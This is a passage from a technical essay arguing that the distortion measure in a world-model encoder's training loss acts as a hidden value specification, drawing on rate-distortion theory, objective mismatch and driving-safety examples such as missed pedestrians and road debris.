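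The 2022 work showed that an encoder that copies only constant noise can reach zero loss, but not that training would prefer such an encoder. In an appendix, *H-JEPA* (2026) argues that it would, and defines "slow-feature collapse" as the case in which the code stays constant throughout an episode and depends only on the background. To counter this, the model also learns to infer the agent's action from the change between two observations (inverse dynamics).

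Inverse dynamics also creates a blind spot, because it favours what the agent controls. Zhang and colleagues studied this with StarWM, a modified DreamerV3 in which an attention module selects the image regions that enter the latent state. By default, the module learns from inverse dynamics and a contrastive signal, without reward. In one task, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. The ball moves only passively, and the model failed to capture it. The average return was 98 with randomly changing backgrounds and 114 with a continuous video background. Adding reward prediction to the module's training raised these returns to 303 and 304.

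In another task the agent had to reach a stationary target. The default model still represented the target when the background frames changed at random, with a return of 690. A continuous video reduced the return to 391, because the video, like the target, stayed consistent within an episode and dominated the contrastive signal. With reward prediction the return was 789. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model cannot learn from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters. Much of what a car must avoid fits that description, including debris, parked vehicles and pedestrians walking at a steady pace.

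Newer latent-prediction models try to keep more local detail. The loss behind V-JEPA 2.1, as *Human-JEPA* (2026) presents it, adds a second term for the patches that the encoder can see, with a factor λ to set its weight:

L = ‖ẑ_hidden − target_hidden‖₁ + λ ‖ẑ_visible − target_visible‖₁

In the standard version, the targets for visible patches come from the moving copy of the encoder and can drift with it during training. *Human-JEPA* instead takes them from a frozen copy of the starting network. This gives the second term stable targets, but they still come from a network rather than the scene itself, so training would still not penalize the encoder for dropping a detail that the starting network had dropped.

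Two models in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* produced blurred robot reconstructions. One of them, LeWM, belongs to the latent-prediction family. The paper notes that fine details like those blurred here distinguish the small changes in gripper position and object alignment that the choice of action depends on. The paper's own model preserved the gripper, mug and plate more closely.

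### Accurate predictions and poor control

Both families rest on the assumption that a model which predicts well will also support good decisions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this assumption on models that predicted physical states directly, without images. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated cheetah. For each model, they measured the likelihood (the probability it gave to what happened next) and the reward a planner earned with it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs, but they found no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states.

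They also searched for a model that predicted well and controlled badly. They started with a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward while heavily penalizing any fall in likelihood. The resulting model earned 98, and its likelihood was slightly higher than before. The planned actions looked similar except at one moment, when a small change in the model altered the outcome. Ordinary training doesn't include such a search, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a model arises. It does show that the loss can rate a model that controls much worse as equally good, or even better.

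Lambert and colleagues proposed a weighted loss in which errors near the best trajectory count more than errors far from it. This improved control when training sets were small, but the designer has to know the best trajectory beforehand. Training only on points very close to that trajectory made control worse, because the model was unreliable when the planner strayed from it. Similarly, a model trained only near the intended path might be unreliable in near-misses, which lie off that path.

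By 2023 there was enough research on the problem for Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) to survey it in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The problem persists in larger models. In *RoboPhys-3D*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) evaluated four video world models on 50 robot manipulation tasks. They scored the generated videos for appearance, checked the positions of objects, converted each video into robot actions and ran those actions in a simulator. The checks on object states and execution revealed substantial failures that visual quality scores and judgments by vision-language models had missed.

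### Reward and value prediction

One response to the mismatch is to train the model only on quantities that planning uses. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns this way. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, its loss has the form

L = Σₖ [ ℓ(reward)ₖ + ℓ(value)ₖ + ℓ(policy)ₖ ]

where k counts steps into an imagined future. The first part compares the predicted reward with the one received. The second compares the predicted value, which is the total reward expected from that point on, with a later and better estimate. The third compares the predicted probabilities of each move with those that a tree search produced. TD-MPC2, a system for continuous control, also predicts rewards and values, and adds a term for predicting its own next latent state. It therefore shares some of the properties of JEPA models.

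An encoder trained on MuZero's loss can merge two observations without penalty if they lead to the same rewards, values and move probabilities. The number of pixels that an object covers no longer matters directly. The ball in Pong determines who scores, so an encoder that dropped it would cause large errors in value. This type of loss therefore addresses the failures in Atari games well. Hutson and colleagues note that MuZero is very effective in Atari, Go and chess, but that Dreamer-type agents with image reconstruction can still do better in domains with complex actions.

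Kim's second proposition gives the formal reason for such a design. A latent state can contain enough information to predict future observations and still lose distinctions that affect which action is best. Value prediction targets those distinctions, but only where they affect the reward. If a driving reward depends only on progress and collisions with other cars, and running over debris changes neither, the exhaust pipe has no effect on the loss.

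Even a reward that includes the hazard can give it very little influence on the encoder. Suppose that driving on towards the pipe carries a 2% chance of damage that reduces the reward by 10 units. An encoder that drops the pipe then overestimates the value of that frame by 0.2. Under squared error, this adds 0.04 to the loss in frames with a pipe, or 0.00004 on average if one frame in a thousand has one. An error of 0.01 in the value of every frame would add 0.0001, more than twice as much. The pipe's small size no longer matters, but dropping it still adds little to the loss because damage is unlikely and few frames contain a pipe.

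Averaging also merges different kinds of risk. A guaranteed delay with a penalty of 1 and a 1% chance of a crash with a penalty of 100 have the same expected penalty. A model that predicts only expected values can be accurate without distinguishing them, so if designers later decide to treat crashes more strictly, the latent state may not contain the difference.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues puts the chosen variable Y directly into the training objective. With Z as the short code for the observation X, the encoder has to

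minimise I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

The effective penalty that follows from this objective is

d(x, z) = KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ) = Σ_y p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y|z) ]

The penalty is the divergence between the prediction of Y from the full observation and the prediction from the code. It is zero when the predictions match, however different the two scenes look.

For the driving example, let Y be whether the car will have to brake in the next two seconds. Suppose the probability is 60% in frames with a pipe and 1% in all others, and that one frame in a thousand has a pipe. If the encoder gives all frames the same code, the prediction from that code is 1.06%. The penalty for a frame with a pipe is then

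0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.0106) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.9894) ≈ 3.0 bits

If Y is the speed limit instead, losing the pipe carries no penalty, because the pipe gives no information about the speed limit. Only the choice of Y differs between the two cases, so that choice is the specification. The average penalty still depends on how often a pipe appears, so even with the better choice of Y, losing the pipe adds only about 0.003 bits per frame.

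RePo, a method that Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RePo*, applies the idea to world models with reward as Y:

maximise I(z; r | a) subject to I(z; o | a) < ε

RePo aims for latent states z that are informative about the rewards r, given the actions a, while carrying less than ε of information about the observations o. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so RePo replaces the first with the accuracy of a reward predictor and the second with the KL term from Dreamer's loss. In effect, it removes Dreamer's image reconstruction and puts an explicit limit on the rate. A television in the background changes unpredictably and carries no information about the reward, so encoding its picture uses some of the limited rate without improving reward prediction.

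Zhu and colleagues tested this with a real wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room. Two televisions along its route played random YouTube videos. After 15,000 steps of experience, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of trials and Dreamer in none. In simulation, RePo also learned faster and scored higher than earlier methods on six control tasks with video backgrounds. A separate decoder trained on RePo's latent states could reconstruct the agent but little of the background. Dreamer's reconstructions showed more of the background and less of the agent.

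These results favor discarding information, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the learned model is no longer independent of the task, because it captures only what is relevant to that task. They suggest predicting several rewards at once. Their opening illustration lists moving humans among the "spurious variations" that a robot should learn to disregard. That is reasonable for a simulated arm whose reward depends only on a cube, but the same reward would not train a robot in a real kitchen to keep track of the people around it.

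### Distortion as regret

Another approach measures distortion by what the compressed description does to decisions. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, study an agent in an unknown environment with too much in it to learn. The agent settles for a target action, which may be worse than the best action but takes less information to identify. Regret is the reward it loses by doing so. Their loss is

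L = I(ℰ; Ã) + β E[ (r̄(A*) − r̄(Ã))² ]

where ℰ is the environment, Ã is the target action, A* is the best action, and r̄ is the average reward of an action. The first term is the number of bits that the agent must learn about the environment, and the second is the squared regret. The solution has the same exponential form as in classical rate-distortion theory, with squared regret as the penalty.

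Under this measure, the agent has reason to distinguish two environments only if some action has different regret in each. For example, it has reason to distinguish a clear lane from a blocked one, because the best action differs. The measure therefore comes close to preserving hazard-relevant detail, if the reward reflects safety.

The form of the measure still matters, because squaring the regret can change which action is better. For example, if 5% of lanes are blocked, driving on has a regret of 10 when the lane is blocked, and braking has a regret of 1 when it is clear, then an agent with no information has an average regret of 0.5 if it always drives on and 0.95 if it always brakes. Driving on is better. With squared regret, the averages are 5 and 0.95, so braking is better. Earlier work by Russo and Van Roy used plain regret, while Arumugam and Van Roy use its square. For a car, the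 square would give more weight to avoiding large losses.

The 2021 method applies to bandit problems, in which each action has an immediate reward and no delayed effects. A second paper by Arumugam and Van Roy, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), extends the formulation to long sequences of actions and defines distortion as the shortfall in total reward, but it develops and tests algorithms only for bandits. In both papers the agent compresses its knowledge of an environment, not a stream of camera frames. Applying regret to an image encoder would also require an estimate of how much reward each omission loses, which a designer may not have for a hazard the system has never encountered.

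### Sufficient for the task or sufficient for safety

Keeping every detail is not a safe default either. Zhang and colleagues trained models on a shape that appeared in front of random videos. The agent's actions changed the shape's form, size and colour, while its position was random in every frame. DreamerV3 encoded the random position almost perfectly, but its record of the shape's form collapsed when it predicted 15 steps ahead without new frames. StarWM discarded most of the information about position and retained form, size and colour almost perfectly over the same 15 steps. If the shape's form had distinguished a hazard, StarWM's encoder would have been safer even though it discarded more.

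The details an encoder discards should be irrelevant to safety as well as to the task. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), draws this distinction. Two histories of observations can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something an agent needs to know to choose a safe action. For example, a delivery robot's reward might depend only on arriving on time. If a cardboard box and a sleeping dog would delay it equally, one code for both is sufficient for the task. It is not sufficient for safety, because the robot can brush against the box but should keep away from the dog. A designer can add a safety cost as a further prediction target, but the encoder may still discard safety-relevant details that the cost leaves out.

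The survey discusses RePo and Policy-Shaped Prediction as evidence that representation and control can have different needs. It cautions that neither study establishes which latent features encode a physical hazard outside controlled conditions, and that a feature being irrelevant to reward is not evidence that it is irrelevant to safety. The experiments support this caution, since they measured returns and success rates on running, standing, handling objects and reaching a goal. A higher return in front of a distracting video shows that the encoder dropped the video or at least kept it from interfering, but it does not show what else the encoder dropped.

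Wang and colleagues also define a "decision-critical error" as one that changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are feasible, which plan ranks as safest, or which action the system selects. An indicator equals 1 if any of these changes and 0 otherwise. A missing exhaust pipe scores 1 if it turns "change lane" into "drive on", while a wrong shade of asphalt that changes no decision scores 0. The result depends on the planner and the plans it considers, so the same omission can be harmless in one vehicle and critical in another.

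## In what sense a distortion measure specifies values

The case for treating a distortion measure as a choice of values rests on four premises:

1. An encoder with a limited rate must discard some information.
2. The distortion measure ranks the possible errors, and this ranking determines what the encoder discards.
3. Ranking errors by how much they matter is a value judgement.
4. Later components cannot recover what the encoder has discarded.

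If all four hold, the distortion measure limits how safe a system can be before any reward function comes into play.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, make the related argument that a robot's representation has to reflect what people care about, as well as being good enough for the task. A robot carrying a coffee mug, for example, may take account of how efficiently it moves or how the mug is oriented. If its representation omits the mug's orientation, the robot has no way to avoid spilling the coffee.

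### Larger budgets

The first premise depends on how tight the rate is. *A Constructive Theory of Closed-Form Rate-Distortion Functions* (Xu, Huang and You, 2026) shows that a rate equal to the entropy leaves no uncertainty about a discrete source with finite entropy, whereas for a continuous source the required rate grows without limit as the remaining uncertainty shrinks. Camera frames are digital, and therefore discrete. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, never needs more than 98,304 bits. One could therefore object that a high enough rate makes the choice of distortion measure irrelevant.

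In driving, computing time keeps the budget small. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual image networks produce thousands of tokens per frame, which a planner must process for hundreds of candidate trajectories. Adding cameras or raising the resolution makes the problem worse. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) reduced the number of image patches used in planning by a factor of 16 and the length of each patch's description by a factor of 4. This made inference 100 times faster, and planning performance held up. Even so, predicting eight frames for each of 256 candidate trajectories took 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres.

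A higher bit rate also doesn't ensure that an encoder preserves a hazard if the distortion measure doesn't penalize its loss. Squared pixel error slightly penalizes losing the exhaust pipe, so an encoder with enough bits will eventually include it. If a reward-based measure assigns that loss no penalty, an optimal encoder need not keep the pipe, however high the bit rate. The objection therefore narrows the thesis to cases where the bit rate is tightly limited or the measure ignores the hazard entirely.

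### Reading the penalties from an encoder's errors

A written measure ranks errors by definition, since it gives each one a number. It is also possible to work backwards, from an encoder's errors to the penalties for which it would be optimal. Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003), in *To Code, or Not to Code*, give the formula, which they credit to a textbook by Csiszár and Körner. Let s be the original and ŝ its reconstruction. A mapping from originals to reconstructions that carries some information is optimal, meaning that it reaches the rate-distortion function, exactly when

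d(s, ŝ) = −c log p(s|ŝ) + d₀(s)

Here p(s|ŝ) is the probability that the original was s given the reconstruction ŝ, c is any positive number, and d₀ is any function of the original alone. A measure of this form is the encoder's implied measure. The implied penalty for confusing a different original s with ŝ is low if s is quite likely given ŝ, and infinite if the encoder never makes that confusion.

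Xu and colleagues prove that a measure of this form is sufficient. Their argument, simplified, splits the average penalty into two parts. The first, the average of d₀(s), depends only on how often each original occurs, so it is the same for every encoder. The second is c times the average of −log p(s|ŝ). For any encoder, this is at least c times the uncertainty about the original that remains once the reconstruction is known, with equality for the encoder that p(s|ŝ) describes. Any other encoder with the same or a lower average penalty must therefore leave no more uncertainty than this one, so it carries at least as many bits. Xu and colleagues also require the penalties for reconstructions that the described encoder never uses to be high enough that using them would bring no gain.

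Suppose an encoder describes objects at the roadside, which are cars, posts or pedestrians. The table shows what happens to 1,000 of them.

| Actual object | Reconstructed as car | Reconstructed as post | Reconstructed as pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (510) | 490 | 16 | 4 |
| Post (293) | 5 | 256 | 32 |
| Pedestrian (197) | 5 | 128 | 64 |

The decoder outputs "post" 400 times, and in 128 of these cases the object is a pedestrian, so p(pedestrian | "post") is 0.32. It outputs "pedestrian" 100 times and is right in 64 of them, so p(pedestrian | "pedestrian") is 0.64. With logarithms to base 2 and c = 1, the penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for a post is log₂(0.64/0.32) = 1 higher than the penalty for reconstructing a pedestrian correctly. The next table gives all the implied penalties, with d₀ chosen so that correct reconstructions have a penalty of zero.

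| Actual object | Reconstructed as car | Reconstructed as post | Reconstructed as pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Post | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Under these penalties, mistaking a pedestrian for a post is a sixth as bad as mistaking the pedestrian for a car, and no worse than mistaking a post for a pedestrian. Few designers would endorse that. The encoder turns 65% of pedestrians into posts but only 11% of posts into pedestrians, which gives a different impression of the penalties. These error rates differ because posts are more common, and the formula separates that effect from the penalties.

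### What the errors leave open

The encoder's errors do not determine d₀ or c. Adding 100 to all three penalties in the pedestrian row does not change which encoder is best, because the encoder does not affect how often pedestrians appear. The factor c multiplies every penalty, and it cannot be separated from the weight given to saving bits. Designers who care a great deal about both errors and saving bits can end up with the same encoder as designers who care little about either. We can therefore infer from the errors how the penalties for different confusions compare with one another, but not how bad a confusion is compared with something outside the measure, such as a delay.

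Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, faces a similar ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that receive a bonus for choosing their actions with some randomness. For decisions with no later consequences, their result reduces to

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s)

where f is the reward for action a in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes that action, λ is the size of the bonus, and v is any function of the state. With the original as the state, the reconstruction as the action and the sign reversed, this is almost the formula for the implied measure. The encoder's version also corrects for how often the encoder uses each reconstruction.

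Decisions with later consequences add ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue what different kinds of evidence leave undetermined about the reward function. One example is potential shaping, which rewards an agent for entering a state and takes the reward back when it leaves. This changes the reward function but not the best behaviour. Skalse and colleagues point out that such ambiguity is harmless if all the candidate reward functions lead to the same outcome.

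Ambiguity about the reward can become harmful in a new environment. Suppose that in training an action leads to place A half the time and to place B half the time. We can then infer only the average reward of the two places from behaviour. They might be worth 10 and 0, or 0 and 10. If the same action always leads to A after deployment, it is worth 10 under the first candidate and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the training environment.

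The freedom to choose c and d₀ matters less, because neither changes which encoders offer the best trade-offs between bits and penalty, however common pedestrians are.

Neither kind of inference works for cases that never occur. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour does not constrain the reward for situations that have zero probability under the agent's policy. Likewise, if a test set contains no overturned trailers, the encoder's errors on it give no information about the penalty for losing one. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of a system that never encountered lava in training. It has no reason to treat lava as good or bad, and may later find it on the best path to a goal. Dragan recommends that a system stay uncertain about the reward instead of settling on a single estimate.

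Deterministic behaviour reveals less than random behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a deterministic agent shows which action it considers best, but not by how much. An encoder that always gives the same output for the same input has a similar drawback. Its errors show which objects it merges, but the formula assigns an infinite penalty to every other confusion, so there are no finite penalties to compare across different kinds of confusion.

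### Whether an implied measure is trivial

Gastpar and colleagues observe that any code is optimal for some distortion measure, given a suitable cost for using the channel. Even a badly broken encoder would then have an implied measure, so it may seem empty to say that an encoder "has" values of this kind.

The same point arises in a debate about goals in AI systems. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts Rohin Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, even that of a creature that only twitches, so maximising some utility function is not evidence of having goals. Likewise, having an implied distortion measure is not evidence that an encoder or its builders care about anything.

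Every encoder has some table of penalties, but the specific penalties differ between encoders and can still be informative. If a table makes mistaking a pedestrian for a post one-sixth as bad as mistaking the pedestrian for a car, designers can compare those two penalties with what they intended.

Xu and colleagues note that the errors at a single operating point yield only a candidate measure, while a whole rate-distortion curve requires one fixed measure that fits at every point. An encoder can fail this stricter requirement, and a tester could check by running it at several rates and seeing whether the same table of penalties, apart from c and d₀, explains the errors each time. Cao and colleagues use a similar strategy for rewards, showing that observing an agent under two discount factors (which set how much later rewards count) or in sufficiently different environments can determine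 the reward up to a constant.

Gastpar and colleagues also point out that the measure for a long block need not be a sum of penalties for its individual symbols. Requiring such a sum, as designers normally would, rules out many of the contrived measures that make the claim trivial. An encoder that carries no information fits every measure, so the penalties cannot be inferred from its errors. The objection therefore limits the thesis to particular measures that people can test and compare with their intentions.

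### Architecture and training data

Another objection is that the training loss is only one of several influences on what an encoder keeps, and the architecture is another. Driving systems often shorten their image descriptions by averaging over neighbouring regions, which treats all inputs as equally informative. This in effect reduces the weight of small objects without changing the loss. Kirby and colleagues replace the averaging with a fixed number of tokens per camera, whose content the network learns to choose.

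Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, measured how much such influences can matter. They gave people and 18 image-recognition networks the same task of sorting images into 16 categories. The images were blurred, noisy or degraded in other ways. From each table of confusions, they estimated a matrix of error penalties, then computed the trade-off between bits and errors that it implies. The resulting model closely reproduced the observed confusions.

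The trade-offs differed between families of networks even at equal accuracy. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, was about as accurate as the people, but its trade-off curve was steeper and bent more sharply. Training data also had an effect among networks that shared one architecture but had learned from images with different kinds of degradation. One group came closer to the human curve but was less accurate than people, while two others were more accurate and had curves that bent less sharply than the human one. These networks are classifiers with no explicit rate limit, so the inferred penalties describe their behaviour rather than a specification anyone wrote.

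An encoder's errors are hard to interpret because an encoder that loses pedestrians may be a good solution for a measure that neglects them or a poor solution for a measure that protects them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows a corresponding problem for people, whose behaviour fits any reward function given a suitable assumption about how they plan. Someone who always picks the best action for a goal behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst action for the opposite goal. These two explanations are about equally simple, so preferring the simpler one does not tell us which is right.

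Engineers have an advantage over anyone who studies people because they can read the loss and repeat the training. If a larger network or longer training restores the pedestrians, the original loss probably didn't cause their disappearance. In Bal's small networks, for instance, more training stopped rare features from sharing dimensions.

The objection changes what the thesis is about, because the written loss is only one cause of an encoder's priorities. The implied measure describes the combined effect of loss, architecture, data and optimiser. A safety reviewer needs to know both the written loss and the implied measure. The objection does not defeat the thesis, because changing the loss still changes which errors the encoder makes.

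### When ranking errors is a value judgement

Suppose the designers of the roadside encoder raise the penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for a post from 1 to 6 and keep every other number the same, including the penalty per bit. The right-hand column of this table shows the result of solving for the best encoder again.

| Outcome per 1,000 objects | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians reconstructed as pedestrians | 64 | 192 |
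| Pedestrians reconstructed as posts | 128 | 1 |
| Posts reconstructed as posts | 256 | 96 |
| Posts reconstructed as pedestrians | 32 | 189 |
| Bits per object | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The rate hardly changes, but almost all the errors are now posts mistaken for pedestrians rather than pedestrians mistaken for posts. Passengers sit through many needless slowdowns, but pedestrians are much safer. We can use information theory to find the best encoder for either penalty, but not to decide which penalty is right.

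The choice of distortion measure also depends on facts, such as how often a missed pedestrian leads to a collision and how much delay a false alarm causes. But how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a collision is a value judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that what ought to be does not follow from what is without further assumptions. Similarly, a table of confusions shows what an encoder does, but someone has to judge whether that is acceptable.

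Some rankings are uncontroversial, such as one that leads an encoder to discard sensor noise. Others follow from a goal that people have already stated, as when designers define distortion as the reward lost when the encoder omits something. The value judgement in the distortion measure then comes from the reward.

The designers may also have made no value judgement. Someone who picks squared error because it is easy to compute probably has no view on the relative importance of pedestrians and posts. But the choice still influences which errors the encoder makes, so it has the effect of a value judgement even if nobody intended one. This weaker premise is enough for the argument.

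### What later components can recover

The fourth premise follows from Shannon's rule that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Xu and colleagues give the exact loss at a further step. If X is the original, Y the encoder's output, and X̂ a reconstruction made from Y alone, then

I(X; Y) − I(X; X̂) = I(X; Y | X̂)

The right-hand side is the information about the original that remains in Y once X̂ is known. A decoder loses no information about the original if it passes on the full probabilities of the possible originals, but it can lose some if it passes on only its single best guess, an average, or a random sample of them.

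The rule covers only components that get their information through the encoder. A map, a later frame, or a radar with its own connection to the planner can supply what the encoder dropped from the current frame. The fourth premise, that no later component can recover the lost information, therefore holds only if the component has no other source for it. Many vehicles have other sources, so the choice of measure is less critical for them. A vehicle that relies only on cameras, all sharing one encoder, has much less protection.

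### Limits on safety before any reward

In the first version of the roadside example, the planner receives "post" 400 times. It can slow down each time, which protects 128 pedestrians but also slows the car for 256 posts and 16 cars, or it can drive on each time, which puts the pedestrians at risk. The reward function favors slowing down if it penalizes failing to slow for a pedestrian more than about twice as much as slowing for no reason. But no reward function can make the planner slow down for the 128 pedestrians and drive on past the 256 posts, because the planner receives the same description for both.

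The reward itself may depend on the encoder. *What Matters to You?* (2023) describes a robot that needs a choice of visual representation and reward before it can optimise anything, and that computes the reward from the representation. If the representation omits a hazard, even a carefully designed reward function cannot penalise hitting it.

Dragan's example of a cleaning robot shows how this affects efforts to teach machines what people want. The robot is told to tidy a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. Dragan once worried that a robot would not know to leave it standing, but notes that current language models probably do. The model can use that knowledge only if its input still describes a house of cards. If the encoder reduces it to "clutter on table", nothing in the input indicates a need for care, and uncertainty about the reward gives the model no reason to ask.

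The remaining objection, that a distortion measure differs in kind from a reward function because it produces no actions, is largely right. A reward can make an agent seek something out, including something harmful, whereas an encoder that merges pedestrians with posts does not make a car drive at either. The measure limits which distinctions the agent can act on, and the reward selects among the policies that remain. In some ways, a badly designed distortion measure is more like a badly designed sensor than a badly designed goal.

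The separation is less clean in systems that plan directly with a world model. Choromanska tested models without training any driving policy. The planner received an observation of where the car should end up, predicted the result of each candidate trajectory, and chose among them. With goals 20 metres away on average, it came within 4.0 metres using 256 candidates and 2.8 metres using 8,192. The goals were real future observations, which a car on the road would not have. Planners of this kind usually score a trajectory by how close its predicted code is to the code of the goal. Two outcomes with the same code get the same score, so the encoder helps determine how outcomes are ranked, which is otherwise the role of the reward.

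The objection narrows the thesis by limiting the analogy with rewards, but the conclusion still holds. Limiting which policies are available also limits how safe the system can be, even if the limit doesn't favor any particular action.

### In what sense the specification is hidden

A distortion measure can be a hidden specification even when it is published, as the losses are, in full, in the papers on DreamerV3 and V-JEPA 2. Disclosure varies more among driving systems. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), NVIDIA released the weights of its driving model Alpamayo 1 and the code for running it, but not the training recipe or the 80,000 hours of driving data. Outsiders can study that model's errors but cannot check them against a published recipe. KE:SAI published the code, data and full recipe for its own camera-only driving model, along with a log of more than 50 experiments,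 including failures. Two releases are too few to show how often developers disclose their encoder losses, and a company may well review a loss for safety without publishing the review.

The reasons for choosing a measure can also obscure its consequences. Xu and colleagues explain that exact solutions exist mainly for particular pairs of source and measure. Squared error works well with Gaussian errors, and absolute error with errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak. Even a uniform source is difficult under squared error. Their method derives the measure from cases that have a solution, although they add that physical meaning and the needs of the task should inform the final choice. Exact solutions and the convenience of pixel error are good reasons for choosing a measure, but neither depends on which errors are dangerous.

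The loss may have no terms for the things people care about. A pixel loss is a sum over positions and colours, with no term for pedestrians or posts. A reviewer could read all the training code without learning that one confusion counts a sixth as much as another. To find that ratio, someone has to label the objects and count the trained encoder's mistakes.

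## How bad the result can be when the measure is wrong

An encoder can have a low average squared error on every test and still do badly under the intended measure. Information theorists call it mismatch when a code is built for one distortion measure and judged by another. The theory gives a limit on how bad the result can be.

### What a low training penalty guarantees

Niesen, Shah and Wornell (2008), in *Source Coding with Mismatched Distortion Measures*, suppose we are given a finished code, meaning an encoder and its decoder. We know only that its average penalty under a measure ρ is at most D, and perhaps its rate R, but we want to use it under another measure, ρ̃. Their example is image compression, where engineers often design for squared error because it is simple, although it models human vision poorly. In a world model, ρ would be the training measure and ρ̃ the intended one.

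The worst-case mismatch distortion is

D*(R, D) = max E ρ̃(X, X̂) subject to E ρ(X, X̂) ≤ D and I(X; X̂) ≤ R

This maximum (strictly, a supremum) is the largest distortion under ρ̃ among all rules that pass the test on ρ, whereas the rate-distortion function comes from a search for the best rule within the limits.

Niesen and colleagues prove that, when R is above the minimum rate that D requires, no code within the limits R and D can have an intended penalty above D*. They also prove that some codes come as close to D* as we like when the blocks are long enough. A better guarantee would therefore need facts about the code beyond R and D, such as how its errors are spread over different details. The proofs assume that the source symbols are independent draws from one distribution and that the penalty for a block is the average of the penalties for its symbols.

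If we don't know the rate, the guarantee becomes

min over η ≥ 0 of { ηD + E max over x̂ of [ ρ̃(X, x̂) − ηρ(X, x̂) ] }

Here η is a conversion factor between the two penalties. If ρ̃ is never more than η times ρ, the second term is zero and the guarantee is ηD.

### Wrong weights on a hazard

Suppose both measures are weighted squared errors:

ρ = (x̂ − x)ᵀ W (x̂ − x) and ρ̃ = (x̂ − x)ᵀ W̃ (x̂ − x)

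W and W̃ are matrices of weights. The guarantee is then D times the smallest η for which W̃ − ηW is negative semidefinite, which means that no error makes ρ̃ − ηρ positive. A smaller η would fail because some error would make this difference positive. Doubling an error quadruples both penalties, so larger errors in the same direction would make the difference as large as we like.

When each component has its own weight, η is the largest ratio of intended weight to training weight. If the intended weight on the hazard is 1,000 times the training weight, and the two weights are equal for everything else, the guaranteed bound is 1,000D. The ratio grows without limit as the training weight on the hazard approaches zero, and at zero a low training penalty guarantees nothing about the hazard.

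In the example with nine background components and one hazard, the total squared error was 0.46 with equal weights and 19.45 bits. If the intended weight on the hazard is 1,000, this limit guarantees an intended penalty of at most 460. The encoder from reverse water-filling sends nothing about the hazard, which leaves an error of 0.01 on the hazard and 0.45 on the background. Its intended penalty is therefore 0.45 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.45, far below the limit. An encoder designed for the intended weights would reach 0.85 with the same number of bits.

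A code could get near 460 only by describing the background almost perfectly and putting nearly all of its permitted error into the hazard. No sensible training run would produce such a code, because the hazard's error would be 46 times what the decoder would get by always guessing the average.

Relying on the guarantee also takes more bits. To be sure of an intended penalty of 0.46 when training on plain squared error, the designers would have to reduce the training error to 0.00046, which takes about 69 bits. With the intended weights in the loss, 24 bits are enough.

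For a rare yes-or-no hazard, ordinary optimisation can produce the worst case. In the earlier example of a hazard in one frame in a thousand, with errors tolerated in 0.1% of frames, the best encoder for plain error counting sends nothing, and every error is a miss. Suppose a miss should have a penalty of 1,000 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. The guaranteed upper limit on the average intended penalty is then 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and this encoder's average is exactly 1.

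Niesen and colleagues also bound the harm when the two measures differ only a little. The average intended penalty exceeds D by at most the average, over originals, of the largest amount by which ρ̃ can exceed ρ. If the measures agree on all but one frame in a million, where they can differ by 1,000, the average penalty exceeds D by at most 0.001, but the penalty in the exceptional frame can still be 1,000.

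### Large errors and nearly optimal codes

Two measures can also differ in how fast their penalties grow with the size of an error. Some published models of human vision penalize the size of the weighted error, and others penalize its square. A code with an average squared error of D has an average absolute error of at most √D, but a low average absolute error does not limit the average squared error. For example, an error of 1,000 in one frame per million adds 0.001 to the average absolute error and 1 to the average squared error. An error of a million in one frame per billion also adds 0.001 to the average absolute error, but it adds 1,000 to the average squared error.

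In general, for the worst case to be infinite, there must be reconstructions whose intended penalty, multiplied by the probability of the originals concerned, grows without limit. The training penalty for those same reconstructions must also become negligible relative to the intended one. Camera pixels have a maximum value, so the penalty for a frame normally does too. The guarantee can then be no worse than the largest possible penalty, though that may still be unacceptably large.

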